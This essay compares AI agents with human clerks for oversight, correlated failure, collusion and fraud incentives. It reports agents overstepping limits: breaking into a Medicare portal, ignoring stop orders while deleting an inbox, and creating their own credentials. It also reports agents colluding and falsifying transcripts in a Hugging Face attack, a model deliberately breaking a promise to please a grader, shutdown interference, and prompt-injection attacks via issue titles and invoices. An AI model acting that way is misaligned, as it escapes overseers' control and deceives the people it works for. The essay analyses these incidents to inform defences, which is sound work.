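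In the second case, the user noticed at once. OpenClaw is a free agent that people run on their own computers and often connect to their email, calendar and chat apps. Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had told hers to confirm before acting. In late February 2026, it began mass-deleting the messages in her inbox, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026). She used her phone to order it to stop, but it carried on, and she wrote that she had to run to her Mac mini to stop it.

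Yue had noticed the problem and decided what to do, but she couldn't stop the agent until she reached her computer. The messages she sent from her phone didn't revoke its access. They were more text for the model to read, like her earlier instruction to "confirm before acting", and would work only if the agent followed them. Ending the program on the Mac worked because that command didn't pass through the model. Yue thought the agent had lost her original instruction because her inbox was so large that the software compressed the agent's working context to make room.

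An employee who hears a manager shout "Stop!" nearly always stops, whatever she was doing. Because an agent may not stop when told to, a company that uses agents needs a control that works from outside the agent and that staff can reach from wherever they are.

### The Medicare portal

An AI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026 and finished long before anyone tried to stop it. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model on research questions. According to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), one task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent was supposed to use published statistics.

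The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme run by the agency Services Australia. There it found a flaw that let it run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It retrieved internal files and wrote some of its own. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in *Press conference* (2026) that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer, if you like".

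| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal at around 4 or 5 a.m. | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the national cyber security centre | 88 |
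| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to review billions of earlier runs. An instant off switch would have helped only if someone had been watching on the morning of 19 June.

OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, and sent the news to a mailbox for public tip-offs, where the message sat for almost 36 hours. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called this delay utterly unacceptable, although Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) also quotes him as saying the impact was "relatively minor". The agent took aggregated statistics, and investigators have found no sign that it accessed anyone's medical records.

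The delay still left the flaw open to anyone else who might find it. The first notice, an email from OpenAI, was also wrong about credentials. It stated that OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed them. OpenAI apologised 18 days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and the text that Gibson reproduces lists credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An organisation that has lost credentials needs to replace them, and the email gave Services Australia no reason to do so.

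The case also shows a weakness in the idea that a principal can always revoke an agent. OpenAI could have stopped the agent but didn't know what it was doing, and Services Australia, which had every reason to stop it, didn't know it existed. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the inquiry by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, covers both the reporting duties of AI companies and how agencies pass warnings upwards. OpenAI responded with more monitoring, tighter network restrictions and controls on its models' access to the live internet. The restrictions are likely to help more than faster revocation would, because they apply before anyone notices a problem.

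### Agents without owners

When a clerk leaves, the personnel department normally tells IT to close her accounts. Dern (2025), in *AI Agents*, argues that agents often have no such process and no designated person responsible for what they do. Credentials that outlive their purpose and have no owner are called orphaned credentials. Dern wrote the piece for Oasis Security, which sells software for managing them, and supports the argument with an invented example instead of figures. The piece therefore shows how the problem could arise, but not how common it is.

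In the example, a company uses an agent to cut its cloud computing bill by switching off idle machines. A configuration mistake also lets the agent change the rules about who may access what. Whenever it reaches a machine it isn't allowed to switch off, it creates a new identity with the necessary permissions, finishes the job and leaves the identity in place. If the company later withdraws the credentials it gave the agent, the identities the agent created still work.

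This is plausible, since agents in OpenAI's hacking tests gave themselves administrator access. A payments company can prevent the problem by never letting its agent create credentials or change permissions, and by giving each of the agent's credentials a named owner and an expiry date. If the owner leaves and nobody renews the credentials, they stop working. The worst outcome is then an unpaid invoice, which the supplier will soon report.

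People can hardly revoke an agent that they don't know they have. Krebs on Security describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, that began on 28 January 2026, when someone submitted a problem report with an instruction hidden in its title. Cline used an AI agent to sort these reports, and the agent followed the instruction, a type of attack called prompt injection. The attacker then used further weaknesses to add a malicious package to an official Cline update. Thousands of computers ended up with a copy of OpenClaw, another AI agent, that had full access to the system without their owners' consent.

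Even when the owner knows about the program, stopping it may not be enough. A security tester found hundreds of OpenClaw servers whose settings pages were open to the internet, and warned that an outsider could use such a page to read every credential the agent used. Someone who copied those credentials could keep using them after the owner deleted OpenClaw, until the owner changed each one at each service. An intruder could also make the breach harder to notice by altering what the owner sees, for example by filtering out certain messages.

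Shared credentials cause the opposite problem, because withdrawing them stops too much. The O'Reilly essay describes a misbehaving agent whose key is also used by 12 other agents, so withdrawing the key cuts off all 13. It recommends giving every running instance its own identity, tied to one task and to the person who requested it. The company can then stop one instance without affecting the others, and can see in its records which instance made a payment.

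### Whether agents could survive a shutdown

So far the difficulty has been getting people to press the switch. A capable enough agent might also try to keep running after they pressed it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined this possibility at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and to private information about how they used and monitored the models.

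METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that keeps working on its own when nobody at the company has approved it or knows about it. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running if the company made a high-priority effort to shut it down.

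METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, mostly where progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, all of which an agent would need to stay ahead of people hunting for it. The most advanced models also had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so a monitor could probably read their plans.

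A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's chain of thought.

METR discloses that any of the companies could have dropped out silently and that they could redact private information. It also says it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and disclosing these pressures makes those conclusions more credible, but the companies had some influence over what the public read.

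The break-in at Hugging Face two months later is consistent with METR's finding about shutdowns. The agents set up a new message board after OpenAI blocked their earlier route, but OpenAI had restarted the tests itself and wasn't seriously trying to remove the agents. Hugging Face did seriously try to remove them, and it succeeded.

METR's reassuring conclusion applies to a company that has already noticed the problem and made stopping it a high priority. OpenAI's failures in June and July came before it had done both.

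The conclusion is also getting old, since it covers models from February and March, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Part of the evidence for it has since weakened, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without writing out its reasoning. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed low catastrophic risks, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Neither study tested a shutdown, so they give no direct reason to reverse the May finding, but they make it unwise to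 assume that it still holds for the newest models.

In staged tests, some models have interfered with a shutdown to finish a task, which is another reason to keep the off switch where the agent can't reach it. A payments agent with three narrow tools can't copy itself to another machine or block a command that ends its program. The risk is much greater for agents that can run any command on their owner's servers.

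### The price of stopping

A company that can stop its agents may still hesitate. Stopping makes financial sense when

*chance that the alarm is real × loss avoided > cost of stopping*

Suppose that pausing the 500 agents for an hour costs $10,000 in late fees and overtime. If the alarm is real, perhaps 1% of the 30,000 payments they would have made in that hour are fraudulent, at an average of $4,000 each. The pause then saves 300 × $4,000, or $1.2 million, so pausing is worthwhile if more than one alarm in 120 is real.

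People don't always act on such calculations. An engineer who stops the payments over a false alarm has to explain it to an annoyed finance director, whereas one who waits will usually turn out to have been right. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious alerts sensibly puts the burden on whoever wants to carry on, but 30 minutes is too long for the payments company, whose agents make 15,000 payments in that time. The company would do better to pause first and investigate afterwards.

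Stopping the agents also causes more disruption as the company comes to depend on them. In the first month, the former clerks can still take over for a day. Two years later they have left, nobody remembers how to pay an invoice by hand, and suppliers expect payment within hours. Kolt's warning that ending an agent's work may be disruptive applies most strongly to a company like this. It can limit the disruption by retaining a few people who can pay urgent invoices, and by switching the agents off for an afternoon now and then to find out what breaks. It can also stop only part of the work, such as payments to new suppliers, while someone investigates.

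Employers can also depend too heavily on people, and many small firms would struggle if they had to suspend their only bookkeeper. But a firm that suspends one of its 500 clerks loses only a five-hundredth of its capacity. If a company uses 500 agents that share a model and the fault is in that model, it has to stop all of them.

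## Many copies of one worker

A company with 500 agents has usually rented one model and started it 500 times, so any fault in the model is in every agent and may show up in many at once. Engineers call this correlated failure. Five hundred human clerks would have learned the job in different places and would make different mistakes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis funded by the Australian government, argues that correlated failure has no equivalent among employees who think independently.

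### A hundred workers at 1% each

Suppose a company has 100 workers, and each has a 1% chance of breaking a payment rule on any given day. If the workers are independent, so that one worker's breach makes nobody else's more likely, then

*chance that at least one breaches = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%*

*chance that all 100 breach = 0.01¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰*

If the 100 workers breach independently of one another, the company will in practice never see all of them breach on the same day. If they are perfectly correlated, either all of them breach or none do, and the chance that all 100 breach is 1%.

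| | Independent | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Expected breaches per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days without any breach | 37% | 99% |
| Days with more than five breaches | 0.05% | 1% |
| Days when all 100 breach | Practically never | 1% |

If each breach costs $5,000, the company loses an average of $5,000 a day in both cases. But with correlated workers it loses the money in rare lumps of $500,000, which could bankrupt a small firm that would survive the steady losses.

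The correlated workers also look safer than they are. They have a 55% chance of going 60 days without a breach, while the independent workers break a rule on most days. A manager who compares the two records after two months will probably prefer the agents.

Real copies fall somewhere in between, because a model doesn't always do the same thing twice. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, even at temperature zero. This variation helps, but many copies can still breach together. Suppose that on 2% of days a fraudster sends all 100 agents an invoice that fools each copy half the time. The expected number of breaches is still one a day, but each day has a 2% chance of about 50 breaches.

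Human employees aren't fully independent of one another either, so Reid and colleagues overstate the contrast a little. The American bank Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees over several years for opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for, and all of them had been under pressure from the same sales targets. But they broke the rules at different times and in different branches, and some of them told a newspaper about it years before regulators fined the bank.

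### When both approvers are the same model

Many companies require two people to approve a large payment. Like other forms of the separation of duties, this makes fraud harder, and the second person may also catch an honest mistake. How much the second approval helps depends on how often the approvers make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for this. If both approvers accept a share *p* of fake invoices, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, then

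*chance that both accept a fake = p² + r × p × (1 − p)*

Suppose each approver accepts 5% of fakes, and fraudsters send 1,000 of them.

| Correlation between the approvers' errors | Fakes that both accept |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 17 |
| 1 (identical errors) | 50 |

One approver alone would let 50 improper payments through. A second approver would stop 95% of those if its errors were independent of the first's, and about two-thirds if their errors had a correlation of 0.3. If the two made identical errors, the second would stop none, although the company's records would show two approvals for every payment.

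Two instances of one model with the same instructions are probably closer to the bottom of the table than the top. If hidden text in an invoice causes one instance to pay, it has a good chance of causing the other to pay too, since both read the same invoice. The company could give them different instructions, for example by telling the second to assume that every invoice is fake. That may lower the correlation, but the company would need to test it to find out by how much.

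The two approvers may also influence each other. According to an industry analysis cited in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, the two-person rule breaks down when agents can route approvals through one another. The paper studies a design in which one component drafts actions, a second approves or rejects them, a third carries out only approved actions, and an auditor regularly reviews the record. The payments company could use its ordinary software check of invoices against purchase orders as the second component, since no wording in an invoice can persuade it.

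### How alike different models are

The company could instead rent an agent from another developer to act as its second approver. Several research groups have measured how much this would help, and most of their results are discouraging.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed among the wrong answers. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. If a company replaces both its approvers with more accurate models, the new pair may therefore be more likely to make the same mistakes.

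Three studies found that models from the same developer had more similar errors than models from different developers, though the difference was often small. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models with published weights judge whether statements were true, and took the models' verdicts from their activations as well as their written answers. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) compared 15 models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither.

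| Study | Task | Correlation, same developer | Correlation, different developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | True or false statements (activations) | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Chen | Mix of easier tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | One harder test | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli | Relations between sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Even the largest gap had little practical effect. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, both members of a pair accepted 9.8% of false statements when they came from the same developer and 8.9% when they came from different developers. When the researchers read the activations differently, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. The approvers' own error rates mattered more, so a company should usually choose a more accurate second approver over one from a different developer.

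Adding a third or ninth approver doesn't solve the problem. Kohli calculated how many independent votes a panel is worth:

*independent votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)*

Nine models from seven developers, with an average correlation of 0.391, were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 ÷ 4.13). When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time.

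The difficulty of the questions explains at most about a third of the panel's shortfall, which Kohli estimated by grouping the questions according to how much people disagreed about them. Panels of people also did better, with ten human answers worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. That comparison is rough, because Kohli drew the ten answers from the same pool of human answers that defined which answer was correct. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also reports that models' errors are more alike than people's. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters.

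A majority vote can even be less accurate than a single good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but wrong models often outvoted the right ones, because the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Chen also gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of them. That was more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict, so a company that measures only those correlations will underestimate how often all the models fail together.

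None of these studies involved invoices, so the company would have to measure the correlation on its own fake invoices. But the pattern is consistent enough that the company shouldn't count a second developer's model as a second person. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) suggests that agents need independent models, tools or evidence to give independent judgements. Independent evidence is probably the easiest to supply. If one approver reads the invoice and the other looks only at what the warehouse received, a perfectly forged invoice still fails because no goods arrived.

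### One fix for a thousand copies

Using the same model for every worker also has large advantages. If a thousand human clerks tend to overlook changes in a supplier's bank details, the company has to train each of them. Some will miss the training, others will forget it, and new clerks will need it too. If a thousand agents have the same tendency, the company only has to add one rule to their standing instructions.

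Testing takes less work for the same reason. If one copy handles 3,000 varied test invoices without a problem, the company learns about every copy that has the same model, instructions and tools. To learn as much about each of a thousand clerks, the company would need three million test invoices and about 150 years of working time.

Spot checks are better at finding a fault shared by every copy of an AI agent than at finding one dishonest employee. If one of a thousand clerks is stealing, an auditor who picks ten clerks at random has a 1% chance of including the thief. If a fault makes every copy of an agent pay duplicate invoices, the auditor will find it by testing any one copy with a duplicate.

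But a company benefits from this only if it finds the fault before a fraudster does, because a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the others. A bad correction also reaches every copy at once. If the new rule about bank details accidentally makes the agents trust any change that arrives with a letter, a fraudster can fool all thousand of them with one. The company can limit this risk by trying each change on ten copies for a day before giving it to the rest. A fault in the weights is harder to correct, because a company that rents its agents can only work around the fault until the vendor fixes it.

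### How agents recruit each other

So far the copies have failed together by accident, but they may also cooperate deliberately. Human employees who conspire have to divide the money and trust each other not to confess, and anyone they try to recruit might report them. If each person has only a 1% chance of reporting the plan, the chance of approaching 700 people without a report is 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than one in 1,000.

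The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had few of these problems. At the height of the attack, 533 agents were active on their message board. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of them quickly joined in. One refused entirely because it judged the activity malicious. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

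Nobody had to bribe the agents to cooperate, since most had similar tasks and were already looking for the same information about the scoring. They shared discoveries freely, and the investigators saw little sign of free-riding. Some agents looked for others with little computing budget left and asked them to run experiments that might ruin their own chances but would teach the rest something. One agent agreed to such an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another pressed it to honour its commitment, arguing that it had no score left to lose and that hundreds of others would benefit. The first agent apparently went ahead. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents, which may explain their willingness, but the investigators did not examine this.

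The agents' cooperation had limits. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and carried it out when nobody replied. Another found email credentials and asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. A third vetoed the email as social engineering, and the agent that had asked complied. So agents can restrain each other, although in this incident they rarely did.

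*Colosseum* (2026) tested three tactics that colluding agents could use on other agents. Presenting a bad choice as helpful advice worked most consistently, while claiming authority or trading favours sometimes backfired. This is a problem for a company that wants to prevent collusion among agents that are supposed to advise each other, because the most reliable tactic looks like ordinary teamwork.

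*Sticky Collusion* (2026) is more encouraging. In one experiment, agents with a history of colluding accepted a partner's work without seeing its log in 50 of 60 cases, compared with 5 of 60 for fresh agents. When the researchers closed the channel between the agents, the colluders did so in only 4 of 60. None of the agents covered for its partner. They told the auditor that the log hadn't arrived, which a human conspirator would probably have concealed. The agents in the Hugging Face attack did falsify some records, so a company shouldn't rely on such candour, but it can use fresh instances as reviewers and close the channels between them.

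A mixture of models may help more against collusion than against shared mistakes. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a secret alliance needs both agents to agree, and found that a single model that refused could block most of the alliances other models sought. A group made up only of copies of a model that tends to accept would lack this safeguard.

The payments company also has to look for channels that it didn't mean to create. Its agents may have no direct way to message each other, but if they can all read and write notes about supplier 114, they can use those notes to communicate.

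### Failures that no single agent's limits prevent

A group of agents can cause a loss without colluding and without any of them exceeding its limits. Suppose one agent keeps the supplier records up to date but can't pay anyone, and another pays approved invoices but can't edit the records. A fraudster emails a new bank account number for supplier 114. The first agent enters it, and the second pays an approved invoice for $4,200 into the fraudster's account.

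Reid and colleagues describe several failures of this type. In one, called the confused deputy, an agent that lacks a permission asks a second agent that has it to act, and the second agent treats the request as authorised. They recommend checking the original permission again at every sensitive step instead of accepting another agent's request as proof.

False information can also spread from agent to agent until they all treat it as fact. Reid and colleagues recount a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as evidence that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them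 it wasn't real. The error spread even though the agents came from different developers.

A company can't find such problems by testing each agent separately. Reid and colleagues recommend assembling the whole system in a closed environment and breaking parts of it, for example by corrupting one agent's output to see whether the next one detects the error. They also recommend that agents exchange forms with fixed fields instead of free text. A form for changing bank details could require the name of the person at the supplier who confirmed the change by phone, and the payment system could block payments to the new account until that field is filled in.

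### How many agents one manager can oversee

Even a well-designed system needs someone to look at the cases it can't settle. If a manager spends all her time on this, the number of agents she can oversee is

*agents per manager = 60 ÷ (payments per hour × share sent for review × minutes per review)*

Suppose each agent makes 60 payments an hour, 2% of them need review, and each review takes five minutes. Each agent then needs six minutes of a manager's time per hour, so one manager can oversee ten agents, and the company needs 50 managers for 500 agents. A clerk who makes ten payments an hour needs only one minute, so the same manager could oversee 60 clerks. She covers 600 payments an hour in both cases, so the agents' speed reduces the number of workers the company needs to make payments but not the number of managers it needs to review them.

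If she oversaw all 500 agents alone, she could review only one payment in 2,500. The company will be tempted to have her review faster instead. Reid and colleagues warn that people who face a constant stream of requests start approving them by reflex, trust the system too much and eventually lose the skill to judge its work. They recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing or pausing the agents when the queue exceeds it. They also suggest leaving some ordinary decisions to people so that reviewers stay in practice.

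Most companies will want other models to do part of the reviewing, which lets a company check far more. Wijk and colleagues used AI analysts this way on the Hugging Face transcripts, but the analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings. Wijk and colleagues believed a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors.

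Using an AI reviewer also brings back the problem of two approvers making the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that when one model grades others, it tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. This happens because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. If the paying agent and its reviewer both miss a certain kind of fake, the manager will never see those fakes in her queue.

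She can find out how often this happens by planting fake invoices among the real ones, setting the payment system to block the fakes, and counting how many the reviewer passes. Reid and colleagues recommend the same test for human reviewers. The fakes should include some that have already fooled the paying agents, since a reviewer adds very little if it catches only the ones that don't fool those agents.

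## No life outside work: fewer temptations and fewer restraints

An employer who replaces a clerk with an AI agent removes both a temptation to steal and a restraint against it. A clerk who invents a supplier and pays it $3,000 a month usually has a reason that began outside the office. An agent has no life outside the office, so it can't have a reason of that kind, and defenders of agents count this as a clear advantage. But the clerk's outside life also gives her a great deal to lose if she steals, and an agent lacks that restraint.

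### The fraud triangle

In the early 1950s the American criminologist Donald Cressey interviewed prisoners who had taken positions of trust in good faith and later stolen from their employers. He found the same three elements in their stories, which auditors now teach as the fraud triangle. The thieves had been under pressure, typically from a money problem they felt unable to tell anyone about. They had seen an opportunity to solve it secretly by abusing their position. They also had a rationalisation that let them go on thinking of themselves as honest, and many had told themselves they were only borrowing.

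Suppose the payments clerk has lost $30,000 on sports betting and hasn't told her husband. She knows nobody checks small cleaning bills against other records. She invents a cleaning firm, pays it $3,000 and tells herself she will return the money by Christmas.

An AI agent doing her job wouldn't face most of the pressure. It has no betting losses to hide from a husband. It can't resent last year's pay rise, copy the supplier list for a rival that has offered it a job, or give in to a brother who needs money early. The opportunity is the same, because it depends on which payments the company leaves unchecked.

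It is less clear how agents compare with employees on rationalisation. Cressey's embezzlers needed to rationalise their thefts to protect their opinion of themselves, and there is little reason to think that agents have the same need. But agents also write reasoning that redescribes a forbidden act as an acceptable one, as Mythos 5 did when it called the real internet a simulation. That reasoning was biased towards finishing the task, much as an embezzler's claim to be "only borrowing" is biased towards keeping the money.

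Removing the pressure side of the fraud triangle is a large benefit to a company that mainly fears embezzlement, but it also removes a warning sign. Members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveyed in 2024 reported that the fraudster had been living beyond their means in about two in five cases. People may ask questions when a clerk on $45,000 a year buys a sports car, but an agent that has sent money to the wrong account has no personal spending for anyone to notice.

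The triangle also describes only one kind of rule-breaking. Pressure can come from the job itself, as it did at Wells Fargo, where staff opened false accounts mainly because of their sales targets. Agents may face similar pressure, because their training consists largely of targets.

### Aims from training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developer intended, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Nobody can tell which it has learned by watching its behaviour while the grader rewards what the developer intended.

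*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model cares what its developer wants or follows the grader that scores its work. The team, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers implying that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants. Both copies then got a coding job that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor not to use a certain tool. A model that cares what its developer wants should keep the promise more often when it believes that the leadership wants honesty, while a model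 that follows the grader should keep it more often when it believes that the grader rewards honesty.

The researchers used this indirect method because a model that was simply told the grader's preferences in the prompt might have disbelieved them or recognised a test. They also had to include someone whose wishes conflicted with the grader's. In early trials with only one authority, models tended to assume that the others wanted the same thing, so the researchers could not distinguish obedience to the grader from consideration for the user.

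They applied the method to snapshots from one training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model:

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In one transcript the researchers picked as an illustration, the late snapshot wrote in its reasoning that the leadership objected to broken commitments and that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass. It called its own plan "explicit deception" and then carried it out. The gap also widened on a second task, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

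The pattern held on harmless choices too, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided more with the grader. Their choices shifted much less over training when the researchers instead set users against the leadership, or either of them against an invented EU law. So the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

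These snapshots had received no safety training, and they come from a single run, so the numbers don't describe the o3 that customers used. The rise was also weaker on some of the coding tests, and Højmark and colleagues could not establish why. Results for other models vary widely. After outside researchers trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, its average shift towards the grader on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. The same kind of training raised the shift in another open model, Kimi K2.5, only from 2 to 15 points.

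Still, a disposition like this would give a payments agent something like a clerk's ambition. A clerk may also cut corners to impress her manager, but the agent may be trying to please a grader that doesn't exist at the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did this when they falsified their transcripts for a check that nobody was running. If an empty queue seems like something a grader would score, the agent has a reason to empty it, whether or not the goods arrived.

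More training may not fix this. A developer can penalise the model whenever it breaks a promise in a test, but Højmark and colleagues point out that the model may learn only that this grader penalises broken promises. It would then behave well wherever it expects the same grader, and its behaviour elsewhere would be unpredictable.

### The developer's interests

A clerk may also favour another business over her employer's. The law of agency therefore bars anyone who acts for a principal from profiting personally from the principal's deals, helping the other side, assisting competitors or using confidential information for other purposes. Kolt warned that an AI agent may favour its developer in much the same way.

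If the developer of the payments agent also sells accounting software, the agent might recommend it. The developer might also use the company's supplier prices to train its next model. Kolt raises the case of two customers negotiating through agents from the same developer. If supplier 114 disputes a late fee using an agent rented from the developer of the company's own agent, the same developer's agents would be representing both sides. A human clerk who worked for both a supplier and its customer would lose both jobs when either found out. Developers have also invested heavily in their agents, and it is unsettled how far they may expect those agents to serve their commercial interests.

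The company can deal with this conflict of interest more easily than with a clerk's. It may never learn that a clerk's cousin owns a supplier, but it knows who made the agent. Its contract with the developer can forbid some uses of its data. The company can also swap the names of the developer's product and a rival's, rerun the purchase, and see whether the agent's recommendation follows the name or the product.

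### Bribes, threats and hidden instructions

Nobody can bribe an AI agent with cash, so a fraudster who wants its help will try prompt injection instead, by hiding instructions in an invoice. The costs and returns of the two methods are very different.

| | Bribing the clerk | Hiding instructions for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the fraudster | A share of the money each time | Almost nothing |
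| Danger in trying | She may report him | A filter may flag the text |
| What the worker knows | That she is breaking the rules | Perhaps nothing, if it takes the text for a company instruction |
| Reach | One clerk | Every copy that reads the same text |
| Duration | Until she backs out or loses her job | Until someone clears the context, or the memory if the text got that far |
| Evidence | Often only cash and a conversation | The text itself, in the log |

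If each clerk has a 20% chance of reporting an attempted bribe, a fraudster who approaches ten clerks has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of not being reported. He might instead send 10,000 invoices with hidden text to companies that use agents. If the text works once in 1,000 attempts and each success brings in $4,000, he makes $40,000, and the 9,990 failures cost him very little.

A clerk would also want perhaps $1,000 to risk her job, so bribing her to help with a $500 fraud would lose money. Hidden text can be worth using even for a fraud that small, and it doesn't leave the fraudster with an accomplice who could later testify against him or ask for more.

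Once the company has found the hidden text in one invoice, it can search the log for the same text in all the others and list every payment that may have been affected. It has no similar record to search when someone bribes an employee in a car park. Employers discourage bribe-taking partly by paying people well and giving them a career to protect, neither of which affects an agent. An access limit, such as a block on payments to unconfirmed bank accounts, works on both employees and agents.

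An agent is less vulnerable to threats than an employee. In December 2004 a gang in Belfast took relatives of two Northern Bank officials hostage and forced the officials to help take £26.5 million from the bank's vault. The officials' good character and good pay did not prevent this. An agent has no relatives to take hostage, so a bank that automates such a job protects the person who used to do it as well as its money. The gang could still threaten the engineer who can change the agent's instructions. The bank would have fewer people to guard, but each of them could do more damage than one clerk could.

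### What the clerk would lose

Temptation is only half of the calculation that a would-be thief makes. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people commit crimes when they expect to come out ahead, and a simple version of his condition says that punishment deters a breach when

*chance of detection × penalty > gain*

Suppose the clerk could steal $1,000 with a 10% chance of being caught, and being caught would cost her $20,000. Her expected penalty is 10% of $20,000, or $2,000, which is twice the gain. If she weighs the two calmly, she won't steal. The theft would pay only if the chance of being caught fell below 5%.

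Her employer doesn't have to supply the $20,000. Most of it is wages that she would miss while looking for another job, and she would have to look outside accounting, because references matter there. She might also have a lawyer's bill and a criminal record. She would find it unpleasant to face her family and the colleagues who had covered for her when she was ill. The prospect of all this deters her, and the company pays only her salary.

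It is hard to think of a penalty that an agent could suffer in the same way. A court can't fine it, because it owns nothing. The company can dismiss it, but once its process has ended, it can't miss the wages. If the penalty means nothing to the agent, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0, and raising the chance of detection to 1 still gives 0. A perfect log would therefore deter a dishonest clerk, but with an agent it would only help people stop the breach and repair the damage.

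The other side of the inequality has the same problem, since the $1,000 doesn't motivate the agent either. To apply Becker's condition to an agent, someone has to restate it in terms of what the agent does pursue. If the agent splits invoices because that clears the queue, the payment system could remove the gain by detecting split payments, reversing them and putting the invoice at the back of the queue.

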